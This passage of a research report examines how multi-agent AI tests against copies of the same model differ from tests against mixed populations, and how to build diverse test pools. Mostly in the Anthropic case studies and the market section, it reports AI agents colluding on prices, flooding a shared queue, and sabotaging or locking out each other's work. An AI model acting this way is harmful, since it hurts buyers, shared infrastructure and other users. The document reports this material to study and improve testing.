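| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

A test against copies would overestimate how often these models match a different model (72% for copies, 53% for different models) and underestimate how often they avoid each other (73% for copies, 91% for different models). Different models still agreed more than people did. The copies could have given other valid answers. When the researchers had each model list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, copies agreed only 12% of the time.

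Yuan, Fang and colleagues studied the same problem in a longer task in *Theory of Scene* (2026). Two agents had ten steps to collect eight objects without communicating. In one version, an object counted only if exactly one agent chose it. Two agents with the same preferences over eight objects choose the same one at least one time in eight, whatever those preferences are. Their chance of collecting everything in four steps without a collision is therefore at most 7/8 · 5/6 · 3/4 · 1/2, or 27%.

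With an ordinary reasoning prompt, copies of Qwen3.5-35B collected everything in 41% of these games. When both had to choose the same object, they succeeded in 97%. Qwen3.5-35B paired with Gemma-4-26B scored 53% on the dividing task and 99% on the same-object task, while the two models averaged 45% and 98% with their own copies. With the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the mixed pair scored 51% and 78%, against averages of 43% and 84%. In the dividing task, the gains from mixing models are less than twice their margin of error, but both are in the direction the formula predicts.

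Copies can also avoid collisions if they have some way to tell themselves apart. Yuan and colleagues prompted agents to work out a division of labour and take the part that fit their role. With all randomness switched off, identical copies given this prompt succeeded in 0.7% of the dividing games. When the researchers called one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower", the copies succeeded in every one. The labels had no effect under an ordinary prompt, so the agents also needed the instruction to use them.

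### Anthropic's groups of Claude agents

In August 2026, Anthropic reported several cases of Claude agents making the same choice. In an early version of an experiment where agents built a game together, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group had to build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that could compile itself. These agents could talk to each other, but that didn't prevent the duplication.

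Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different contexts and presumably won't all be Claudes. It still expects agents that face the same situation to act much more alike than people would.

Adding models from other developers would probably reduce collisions over branch names. Anthropic ran no mixed group, so this is an inference from Ballestero and colleagues' questions. The improvement could be limited, because if half the 30 agents came from a developer whose model never chose "mvp-game-loop", and Claude's habits stayed the same, about nine agents would still choose it. Giving each agent its own name to include in its branch name would solve the problem with less effort.

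#### Defecting together

Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards.

It isn't clear that different partners would help. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the earlier examples, two copies that cooperate for the first seven of ten rounds and then defect each earn 7 · 3 + 3 · 1 = 24. Against a tit-for-tat player, the same agent earns 5 in round eight and 28 overall. But against an agent that defects from round six onward, it earns only 19 if it retaliates from round seven. Either player can end cooperation, so a partner with a different plan can end it earlier than a copy would.

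These figures are hypothetical. The nearest evidence is Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiment, where a different partner, Llama-3-8B, made the result worse.

#### The flooded queue

In another experiment, Claude agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they ran programs that asked for a slot 30 times per second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

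Another developer's model might send fewer requests, but a few restrained agents would barely reduce the load. Suppose nine agents send 30 requests per second each and the tenth sends one. The total falls from 300 to 271. If the system accepts requests in proportion to how many each agent sends, the restrained agent gets less than 0.4% of the slots. In a test against copies of itself, the queue would have worked well. No experiment has tested this with several developers' models, so any claim that mixing them would help rests on a guess about how they behave. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but says that whether this works would depend on the model and its instructions.

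#### Matching prices

Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market where all had the same wholesale cost and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched each other's prices to the penny without direct communication, by reading a public board of listings.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) provides direct evidence on pricing in mixed groups. Lee ran markets of four sellers using inexpensive models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. The sellers could see past prices but couldn't communicate. Lee scored each market's profits on a scale from 0% (the competitive level) to 100% (what a monopolist would earn). Markets of Claude Haiku 4.5 copies reached 79%, Gemini copies 72% and DeepSeek copies 24%. GPT-5 nano copies earned no extra profit, but only because their prices rose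 above the monopoly level and drove buyers away.

Mixing models didn't reduce collusion overall. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, because Gemini started with the highest price and others followed. Markets that included Claude were less collusive, because Claude started with a lower price and followed its rivals' price cuts. Only markets with one seller of each model were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

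*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that it matters how the agents differ. Two copies of a DeepSeek model with long-term goals charged about 22% more than the competitive price. The table shows the results of changing one thing in that setup.

| Change | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| One seller cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
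| One seller has less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| One seller runs a smaller model | 21% |
| Three copies | 36% |
| Four copies | 11% |
| Five copies | 3% |

Sellers from different developers may therefore collude if they have similar goals and information. Lee's results suggest that a Claude-only market exaggerates the risk of collusion for markets where Claude competes with other models, while a Gemini-only market may understate it. Applying this to Anthropic's experiment is an inference, because the two markets had different rules. Anthropic's agents also colluded in larger groups than those in which Keppo and colleagues' agents stopped colluding, so adding sellers doesn't reliably have the same effect in different markets.

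#### Incompatible tasks

In Anthropic's most serious case, three copies of a model had different instructions. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Anthropic ran 120 of these four-hour episodes for each model.

Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent forcing the others out or never ended. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, although some Mythos agents locked the others out before agreeing to a truce. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language ran the program fastest, and the losers gave up their tasks.

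All three agents must agree to a truce, but any one of them can lock out the other two. A Mythos 5 agent with two Opus 4.6 agents would therefore probably reach a truce less often than the 98% it reaches with copies of itself. An Opus 4.6 agent might do better with a Mythos 5 partner than with copies of itself, because the partner could explain the conflict and propose a way out. The differences between Claude models are evidence that the choice of model matters, but both predictions are inferences because Anthropic didn't combine models in one episode.

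### Telling a model that its partner is a copy

Copies that know they are copies could in principle use their tendency to choose alike. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose an agent expects its partner to match its choice with probability m. Cooperating then earns 3m on average, and defecting earns m + 5(1 − m) = 5 − 4m, so cooperating earns more if m is above 5/7, or about 71%. This argument does not hold in standard game theory, because neither player's choice causes the other's, but two copies that both accept it will earn 3 each instead of the 1 each they would earn by both defecting.

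In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that the other players were running the same model. Each game lasted one round, and the players could not communicate. The researchers scored the results on a scale where −1 is the worst possible joint result, 0 is the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy, and 1 is the best possible joint result.

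In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna almost always scored above 0. Gemini reached the best possible result in five of the seven types of game. The 11 smaller open models usually scored above 0 too, but several fell below −0.5 in games that reward players for making different choices from each other.

The open models did much worse in games between two teams of two or three agents. With two actions to choose from, eight of the 11 scored below 0 in three of the six types of game. With three actions, nearly all the scores were negative. The researchers didn't test Gemini or GPT-5.6 Luna in teams because of the cost, so the results don't show whether the strongest models have the same difficulty.

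The study also had no control group of models that played without being told about each other. Two copies with the same favourite option would score above 0 in a matching game even without that information. The high scores therefore show that copies can coordinate, but not that knowing about each other helped them.

Hayler and colleagues did compare behaviour with and without this information, and found that it was harmful. In the Cat and Dog game, GPT-5.2 took the safe option of removing the wall about 75% of the time. When told that its partner was an identical instance of the same model, it did so about 5% of the time. The rest of the time it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. Two smaller models that had nearly always removed the wall did so only about half the time when they were told the same thing and saw a dog.

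Telling a model that it is dealing with copies of itself makes signalling look safer, because a copy should find the same code natural. But a model with no consistent code can't share one with its copies. Gemini 3 Pro's copies already shared a consistent code before they were told about each other, so they had little to gain from being told.

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) uses a game in which players receive 10 points in each of 20 rounds and decide how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the players. With two players, each point contributed returns 0.8 points to each player, so contributing raises the pair's total but lowers the contributor's own.

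In two of their three studies, the researchers paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3, and told each model either that it faced another AI agent or, falsely, that it faced itself. In the first study, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less per round when it was told it faced itself and both players had instructions to value the common good. When both had instructions to be selfish, it contributed 3.0 points more. In the second study, the researchers reworded the prompt, stopped asking for reasons and no longer repeated the partner's identity every round. The differences shrank to 0.5 points less and 0.1 points more.

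In the third study, which used four real copies, Sonnet 4 with cooperative instructions contributed up to about 2.5 points more when it knew about the copies. In the earlier studies, it had contributed slightly less when it knew. Telling the model the truth may not explain the reversal, because the group was also larger and each point contributed returned only 0.4 points to the contributor.

| Experiment | Real copies? | Comparison without the information | Effect of the information |
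|---|---|---|---|
| Sinishaw and colleagues | Yes | None | Unknown |
| Hayler and colleagues | Single moves, not full games | Same game without the statement | Less use of the safe option |
| Ballestero and colleagues | Yes | "Another LLM" | Small on average |
| Long and Teplica, first two studies | No | "Another AI agent" | More or less cooperation, depending on model and prompt |
| Long and Teplica, third study | Yes | "Another AI agent" | Mostly more cooperation or no clear change |

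Ballestero and colleagues' comparison is the cleanest, because it changed only the description of the partner and covered both matching and differing. The average effect was too small to distinguish from chance, although models without built-in reasoning became better at differing. The other experiments show larger effects in particular games. Telling agents that they face copies may therefore change the behaviour under test, so testers should tell them this only if the deployed agents will have the same information.

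### Drivers who avoid the same road

A traffic experiment measured how much the danger shrinks when copies are mixed with other drivers. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had drivers choose between two identical roads over many rounds. A trip takes 20 + 80n/N minutes if n of the N drivers use the same road, so an equal split gives everyone 60 minutes.

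Each day, 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini chose between two roads after reading a message saying which had been less crowded the day before. Their trips averaged 64 minutes. When the researchers added a warning that many drivers were expected to switch to that road, about 96% of the agents took the other one, and the average rose to 95 minutes. An agent that switched alone could have saved 69 minutes, but agents rarely switched, even after 100 rounds.

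The researchers also put GPT agents and people together in groups of 20, with the same message and warning. The table shows average travel times in minutes.

| GPT agents in the group | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 62 |
| 5 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 67 | 57 |
| 15 | 80 | 44 |
| 20 | 96 | – |

The agents kept avoiding the recommended road, and the people learned to take it. A test with 20 copies would overstate an agent's travel time by 35 minutes for a group with five agents and by 16 minutes for a group with 15.

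Replacing copies with other developers' models might not help as much as replacing them with people. It helps much less when the other models favor the same road. Ezaki and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each only among its own copies. With the warning, each model chose the recommended road only 13% of the time, compared with 4% for GPT-5.4 mini. If the three models shared the roads equally and kept choosing at these rates, 10% of drivers would take the recommended road, and the average trip would last at least 60 + 160 · (0.1 − 0.5)² ≈ 86 minutes.

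Testing against copies exaggerates the delay in this game, but it also hides how unequal the delay can be between agents and people. Copies are all delayed about equally. In the groups with 15 agents, however, the agents' trips took almost twice as long as the people's, so customers who delegated the choice to an agent would have done worse than those who chose for themselves.

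## Building a test population of different agents

In the traffic experiment, the GPT agents' trips took much longer among copies of themselves than in groups of mostly people. To find such a difference, a tester must choose which partners to include, how to combine them and how much weight to give each. Researchers have built test populations in several ways, each of which reveals different faults.

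### Other training runs and other methods

The easiest way to get unfamiliar partners is to rerun the same training program with a new random seed. Pairing agents from different runs, known as cross-play, exposes conventions specific to one run, as it did in Hanabi, but not habits that the training method produces in every run.

In *Any-Play*, Lucas and Allen (2022) measured how much this matters. They gathered 128 two-player Hanabi agents from nine training methods and had every possible pair play 2,500 games. The table gives the average scores for five of the methods.

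| Method | Self-play score | With other runs of the same method | With other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| SAD with extra task | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 |
| SAD with extra task and other-play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 |
| SAD with extra task and Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 |

Of the nine methods, off-belief learning scored highest when its own runs were paired with each other and lowest when they were paired with other methods. Its runs all reach nearly the same policy, so pairing them is close to a test against copies. For the other eight methods, the two cross-play scores correlate at about 0.95, and pairing each method's own runs would have ranked them almost correctly. A developer with a new method can't tell in advance whether it will be another exception.

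Any-Play, which Lucas and Allen designed, performed best with unfamiliar partners. During training, one player receives a random number at the start of each game, and both players earn a bonus if the second can work out the number from the first one's moves. The first player therefore develops many recognisable styles, and the second learns to adapt to them. Only the second player takes part in the tests.

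The ranking also depends on the pool. Off-belief learning did badly in Lucas and Allen's pool but well with Dizdarević and colleagues' simulated human players. Six of the nine methods in Lucas and Allen's pool build on SAD, whose agents tend to have private codes. They warn that a pool can favour one kind of agent, and that scores from different pools aren't comparable. As a check, they used only partners from three simpler methods to score the methods that prepare agents for strangers or add the extra task, and none of those methods averaged more than 7.4.

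### Partners that require different responses

A large pool adds little if every partner needs the same kind of help. Two cooks in Overcooked may take different routes around the kitchen, yet the same teammate may suit both. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *ZSC-Eval* (2024), therefore choose partners by how differently the tested agent would have to play with them:

1. Draw a random set of bonuses and penalties for events in the game, such as picking up an onion, and add it to the normal reward.
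2. Train a partner on this combined reward alongside a teammate that earns only the normal reward. The teammate learns an approximate best response to that partner.
3. Count how often each event occurs in the teammate's play.
4. Keep the partners whose teammates have the most varied counts, and add half-trained versions of them.

To measure variety in step 4, the researchers put the similarities between teammates in a table and calculate its determinant. For two teammates whose counts are scaled to length 1 and have similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². It is 0 if the teammates play identically and 1 if their counts have nothing in common.

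The evaluation then divides the agent's score with each partner by the score that partner's own trained teammate earns with it. If an agent earns 60 with a clumsy partner and the trained teammate earns 80, the agent gets 0.75. If it earns 100 with a skilled partner and the trained teammate earns 200, it gets 0.5, although it delivered more soup.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues used these partners to rank five training methods and compared the ranking with results from people. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are in the same order.

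| Kitchen | ZSC-Eval partners | Imitators of people | Self-play agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Counter Circuit | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

In Counter Circuit, the method that ranked first with self-play partners ranked fourth with people. Five methods in two kitchens are a small sample, but the partners trained to imitate people needed human data and still predicted the human ranking no better than the self-play partners did.

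The method has two weaknesses. A designer has to write the list of events, so the pool will lack any behaviour they didn't think of. The main score also averages only the middle half of the results, so it can hide failures with a few partners. If an agent gets 0.9 with nine partners and 0 with three others, that average is still 0.9, while the ordinary mean is 0.675. A developer worried about the three failures would have to check the individual results.

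### Majority and minority

A tester may also need to vary how many partners there are, as well as how they play. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, give the example of a self-driving car company that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or, if they sell well, the majority.

Their test suite, Melting Pot, combines a game with a *background population* of held-out partners. The tested agents may practise the game as much as they like but never meet these partners in training. There are three kinds of test:

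- In *resident* mode, the tested agents are the majority.
- In *visitor* mode, they are the minority.
- In *universalisation* mode, copies of one agent fill every seat.

The researchers trained most of the background agents with special rewards for particular behaviours. In one game, players eat berries that grow only if someone cleans a river, and one background agent cleans only when others do. The first version of Melting Pot had 21 games and about 85 tests. The second, which Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) describe in *Melting Pot 2.0*, has more than 50 games and 250 tests.

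Some faults appeared only when agents were tested with the background agents. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents to maximise the whole group's reward. In two games, these agents did about as well in training as agents that maximised their own reward, but scored closer to random play in the tests. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

The universalisation tests showed the opposite problem. In a game about running chemical reactions, agents from one training method did well with their training partners and in the other tests, but badly when every player was a copy of the same agent. In training, each player was an agent that learned separately, and some had specialised in one part of the job. Tests with different agents did not reveal this weakness, which is a good reason to keep a test against copies in the set.

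Melting Pot can also measure how the background agents fare. An agent that earns more by taking from everyone else would look good if judged only by its own score. Agapiou and colleagues suggest using the background agents' earnings as an early sign of how an agent might affect people.

The background agents are only as varied as their designers made them, and a majority test and a minority test don't cover the proportions in between. Contests can bring in partners from more designers. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 25 teams entered language-model agents for tasks such as haggling, organising a strike and forming an alliance between villages. The organisers tested the entries in resident and visitor modes with held-out partners, then had the best ones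 play each other.

Agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Several entrants said their agents had done much better on the public practice scenarios, which suggests that the entrants had fitted their agents to the partners they could see. Every entry ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and the teams supplied only the surrounding code. The studies of mixed teams instead varied the model and kept the code the same.

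### Scripted partners and attackers

Scripted partners follow a fixed rule, so the tester can calculate the best response exactly, as Huynh and colleagues did for the collective-risk game. If an agent does worse than that response, it has clearly played badly, whereas a low score with another language model might be due to the partner. *M3-BENCH* (2026) pairs each model with both a pool of 11 language models and rule-based players that play tit-for-tat, always defect or move at random.

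Scripts take few resources and never change, but few real partners are as simple. A script that only picks moves can't test how an agent handles persuasion. Scripts also reveal only the weaknesses their designer thought to test for.

A partner trained to exploit the agent can find weaknesses that nobody suspected, as the attacks on KataGo did. This shows how badly the agent can do, but not how often it will do that badly. If the attacker fails, a better one might still succeed. Training an attacker also takes a great many games, which is expensive when the agent runs on a large commercial model. Having people take the other side and try to trick the agent costs less, but they will try far fewer strategies.

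### Varying the share of selfish agents

None of these designs measures how an agent's results change as a group's make-up shifts gradually. To test this, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* had three models write strategies for three social dilemmas, half of them required to put the group first and half to be selfish. It then varied the share of each kind in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, with 200 random draws of strategies for each mixture. The models had turned their strategies into code, so even games with 256 players needed no further model calls.

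In a game where players decide whether to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone, the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini collapsed when about 40% of their strategies were group-minded. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did fairly well even when all its strategies were selfish. In another game, where players harvest a resource that can run out, Gemini did well with every mixture in groups of four, but in groups of 64 it reached only half of the possible range even when every strategy put the group first.

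Every mixture in these tests contained strategies from only one model. The tests therefore show how Claude's group-minded strategies perform against Claude's selfish strategies, but not against Gemini's. They also don't show whether group-minded strategies from different models work together.

A simplified example shows why single-model results may not predict this. In the four-player contribution game, the typical group-minded strategy from Claude or GPT was closest to cooperating if at least one other player had cooperated in the previous round. Gemini's was closest to cooperating only if all three others had. Suppose one player always defects, and the other three each follow one of these rules and cooperate in the first round.

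| Players with the lenient rule | Players with the strict rule | Players who keep cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 |

In the third row, the two strict players stop after the first round. The lenient player then sees nobody else cooperating and stops too. The first and last rows show the results for single models. A straight line between them would predict one lasting cooperator in the third row.

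The study did mix the three models in a separate simulation, where 512 users copied the model and attitude of others who earned more. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over in all three games, and the groups ended with 4% to 23% of the possible range, compared with 57% to 91% for groups of four. But the mixture kept changing as users copied each other, so the simulation doesn't show how well any particular combination of models would do.

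### Counting and sampling groups

Testing every combination quickly becomes expensive. If only the number of seats per model matters, m models can fill k seats in

(m + k − 1)! / (k! · (m − 1)!)

ways. Five models can fill six seats in 210 ways. The table sorts these by the number of models in the group, and the last column shows how often each kind would occur if every seat were equally likely to hold any of the five models.

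| Models in the group | Compositions | Share of random groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 50 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 100 | 34.6% |
| 4 | 50 | 49.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 11.5% |

Huynh and colleagues tested only the 50 group compositions that contain exactly two models, which took 1,500 games across three levels of risk. Testing all 210 compositions would have taken 6,300 games, or 378,000 model calls, since each game has six players and ten rounds. Two-model groups were a sensible choice for studying how one Qwen3-235B player affects a group of Gemini players. But about 96% of random groups would contain three or more models, so results from two-model groups are a poor guide to how an agent does on average in random groups.

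Random sampling is a better way to estimate the average. The tester gives the agent one seat, fills each other seat with a partner drawn according to the population shares, runs a game and repeats. If the agent's payoff has a standard deviation of 10 units, the average over 400 games will be within about 1 unit of the true value 95% of the time. This is true no matter how many compositions there are.

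Random sampling is bad at finding rare failures, though. If a kind of group that fails badly makes up 1% of the population, 100 random games will miss it 37% of the time. The tester should also choose some groups by hand. For example, each type of partner could be tested in one group where it fills a single seat and another where it fills every seat except that of the agent being tested. The tester should leave these extra games out of the average or weight them by how common such groups are.

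A single mixed group gives very little information. *Emergence World* (2026) ran five simulated worlds of ten agents, four with one model each and one with a mixture of all four. Ten agents drawn from four models can form 282 different mixtures, and one world can't show whether another mixture would have turned out differently.

Which model gets which role also matters, as it did in ALEM. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) handles this by splitting a set of simulated people into equal groups, running each group on a different model, and then swapping the models until each has run every group. Four models allow 24 possible assignments, and the study used 12 of them.

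#### Averages and worst cases

An agent's average score can hide complete failure with one type of partner. Suppose four developers' agents make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a population. Agent X earns 8 with all of them, while agent Y earns 10 with the first three and 0 with the fourth. Y has the higher average, 9 compared with 8, but it fails in one encounter out of ten. If the fourth developer's share doubled to 20%, Y's average would fall to 8, the same as X's.

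Reporting the lowest score next to the average would reveal a pairing that went badly. But the lowest of many noisy scores is often partly bad luck, so the tester should replay that pairing with new games before relying on the score. The average may matter more for a shopping agent that loses a few dollars at worst, but an agent that can sign contracts also needs to score well in its worst pairing.

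### Choosing the weights

Market shares are an obvious starting point for the weights. With shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, two agents drawn at random run on the same model with probability

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

A test against copies therefore covers 30% of random pairs. For each developer, the figure equals its share, so the largest developer's agents meet copies 40% of the time and the smallest developer's 10%. In groups of six, all the agents run on the same model only 0.5% of the time.

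The tester needs to know each model's share of encounters, which can differ a lot from its share of customers or revenue. If 10% of agents run on one model and each is ten times as active as any other agent, that model accounts for about 53% of all activity. Encounters also aren't random. If half of them take place inside companies that use a single model, and the other half are random with a 30% chance of pairing two agents on the same model, then 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.3 = 65% of all encounters are between agents on the same model.

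Since the true shares are uncertain, the tester can calculate the average for several plausible sets of shares. If one version of an agent has the best average for every set, the tester can choose it without knowing the exact shares.

#### Which agents meet in practice

There is little evidence about real encounters between different agents. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026. Companies mostly used agents internally, for work such as coding and research, or gave them narrow jobs with customers. Few had deliberately connected different agents. The main exception was coding products that start their own helper agents.

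Agents from different developers seem to meet mostly by accident or through customers. Assistants that serve different employees may edit the same document, calendar or code. People have also begun using personal agents, such as the open-source OpenClaw, to contact customer service, where the company's own agent may answer. The consultations describe these patterns but don't give shares for individual developers.

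A company could estimate the share of each type of agent from its own records, but an agent on the open internet may be unable to tell who built its counterpart, or even whether it is dealing with a person. Records also cover only past encounters, and the number of encounters and the mix of agents are changing quickly.

#### Prompts, tools and updates

A developer's market share also covers agents that behave very differently. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* measured how often each model's strategies cooperated in the contribution game, averaged over every sequence of moves the other players could make.

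| Model | Instructions to put the group first | Instructions to be selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 9% |

Changing Claude's instructions moved its cooperation rate by 60 percentage points, while the largest difference between models with the same instructions was 29 points. A pool with one agent per developer, all given the same prompt, would miss most of this variation.

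Tools and memory matter too, because they change what an agent can do and what it knows about a partner. Four models with three kinds of instructions and two sets of tools make 24 types of agent, which can fill six seats in 475,020 ways. A tester has to sample from these combinations and should give extra attention to the instructions that real customers are likely to write. People who send an agent to haggle, for example, will often tell it to look after their interests.

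New releases can change many partners at once. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, note that a single software update can change two million vehicles overnight. Language models also behave differently as partners from one version to the next, as Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro did in the Cat and Dog game. Developers should therefore record the date and exact version numbers with each cross-play result, and repeat the test when a common partner changes. Keeping a few old partners in the pool helps show whether a new score comes from a change in the agent or in its partners.

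### Access to other developers' agents

A developer can buy access to most of its rivals' released models, but the partners its agent will meet next year don't exist yet or are still secret. Even for released models, the developer doesn't get the prompts and tools that other companies have built around them. If a provider's terms of use forbid using its model's output to develop competing models, the developer may be able to run a cross-play test but not train on the transcripts. It may need legal advice about where testing ends and development begins.

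Reid and colleagues suggest that a company without access to other agents should build plausible substitutes, which could include copies of its own agent. They consider testing with substitutes less valid than testing with the real agents, because the result depends on the company's assumptions about how others build theirs. They also propose that marketplaces and other shared platforms require participants to test their agents together. The platform would provide a separate test environment, and all participants would see the results.

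Joint testing also saves money. If ten developers separately test their agents with the other nine, they run 90 sets of games in total. A shared service could run each of the 45 pairs once and give both developers the results.

An outside evaluator could run such a service without seeing how the agents work. Developers could host unreleased models on their own servers, as Dizdarević and colleagues do with their simulated Hanabi players, and the evaluator could keep the transcripts private and publish only scores. Developers would still have to trust the evaluator with evidence of what their next model can do. The evaluator would need a way to check that the version tested is the one the developer later releases.

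Test populations of different commercial language-model agents are still mostly a proposal. Melting Pot, ZSC-Eval and the software behind the Concordia contest are publicly available, but they supply games and partner agents for research, not rival companies' products. Reid and colleagues say several projects are developing shared test environments, but they list a permanent one, where independent companies can enter their own agents, as an open problem.

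#### Testing alone against published partners

Li and colleagues propose a way for developers to test their agents while keeping them secret. A regulator publishes a set of reference agents, called the *seed*, and each developer privately tests its own agent against them. A United Nations regulation already does something similar for cars by setting out cut-in manoeuvres that automated lane-keeping systems must handle safely.

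Two agents that each pass such a test may still be unsafe together. Suppose, for example, that each agent is a point on a line, and two agents are compatible if they are at most 10 apart. If the only seed agent is at 0, agents at −10 and 10 both pass, but they are 20 apart, so they are incompatible with each other.

Adding a second seed agent at 10 solves the problem. An agent now has to be within 10 of both seed agents, which rules out the agent at −10 and leaves only the points from 0 to 10. Any two agents in that range are compatible. Li and colleagues prove that, in general, a larger seed lets fewer agents pass the basic test, but the number that are safe with every other agent that passes stays the same or grows.

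In more complicated settings, the basic test may still admit agents that clash, and a stricter test may reject some that would have been safe. The researchers apply their theory to braking vehicles and to robots finding paths through a warehouse, where a collision is clearly a failure. For language-model agents, the regulator would first have to define an unacceptable outcome, which is much harder for negotiating than for driving. It would also have to choose a seed that reflects how such agents behave, which requires knowing something about rivals' models even though the scheme doesn't require access to them.
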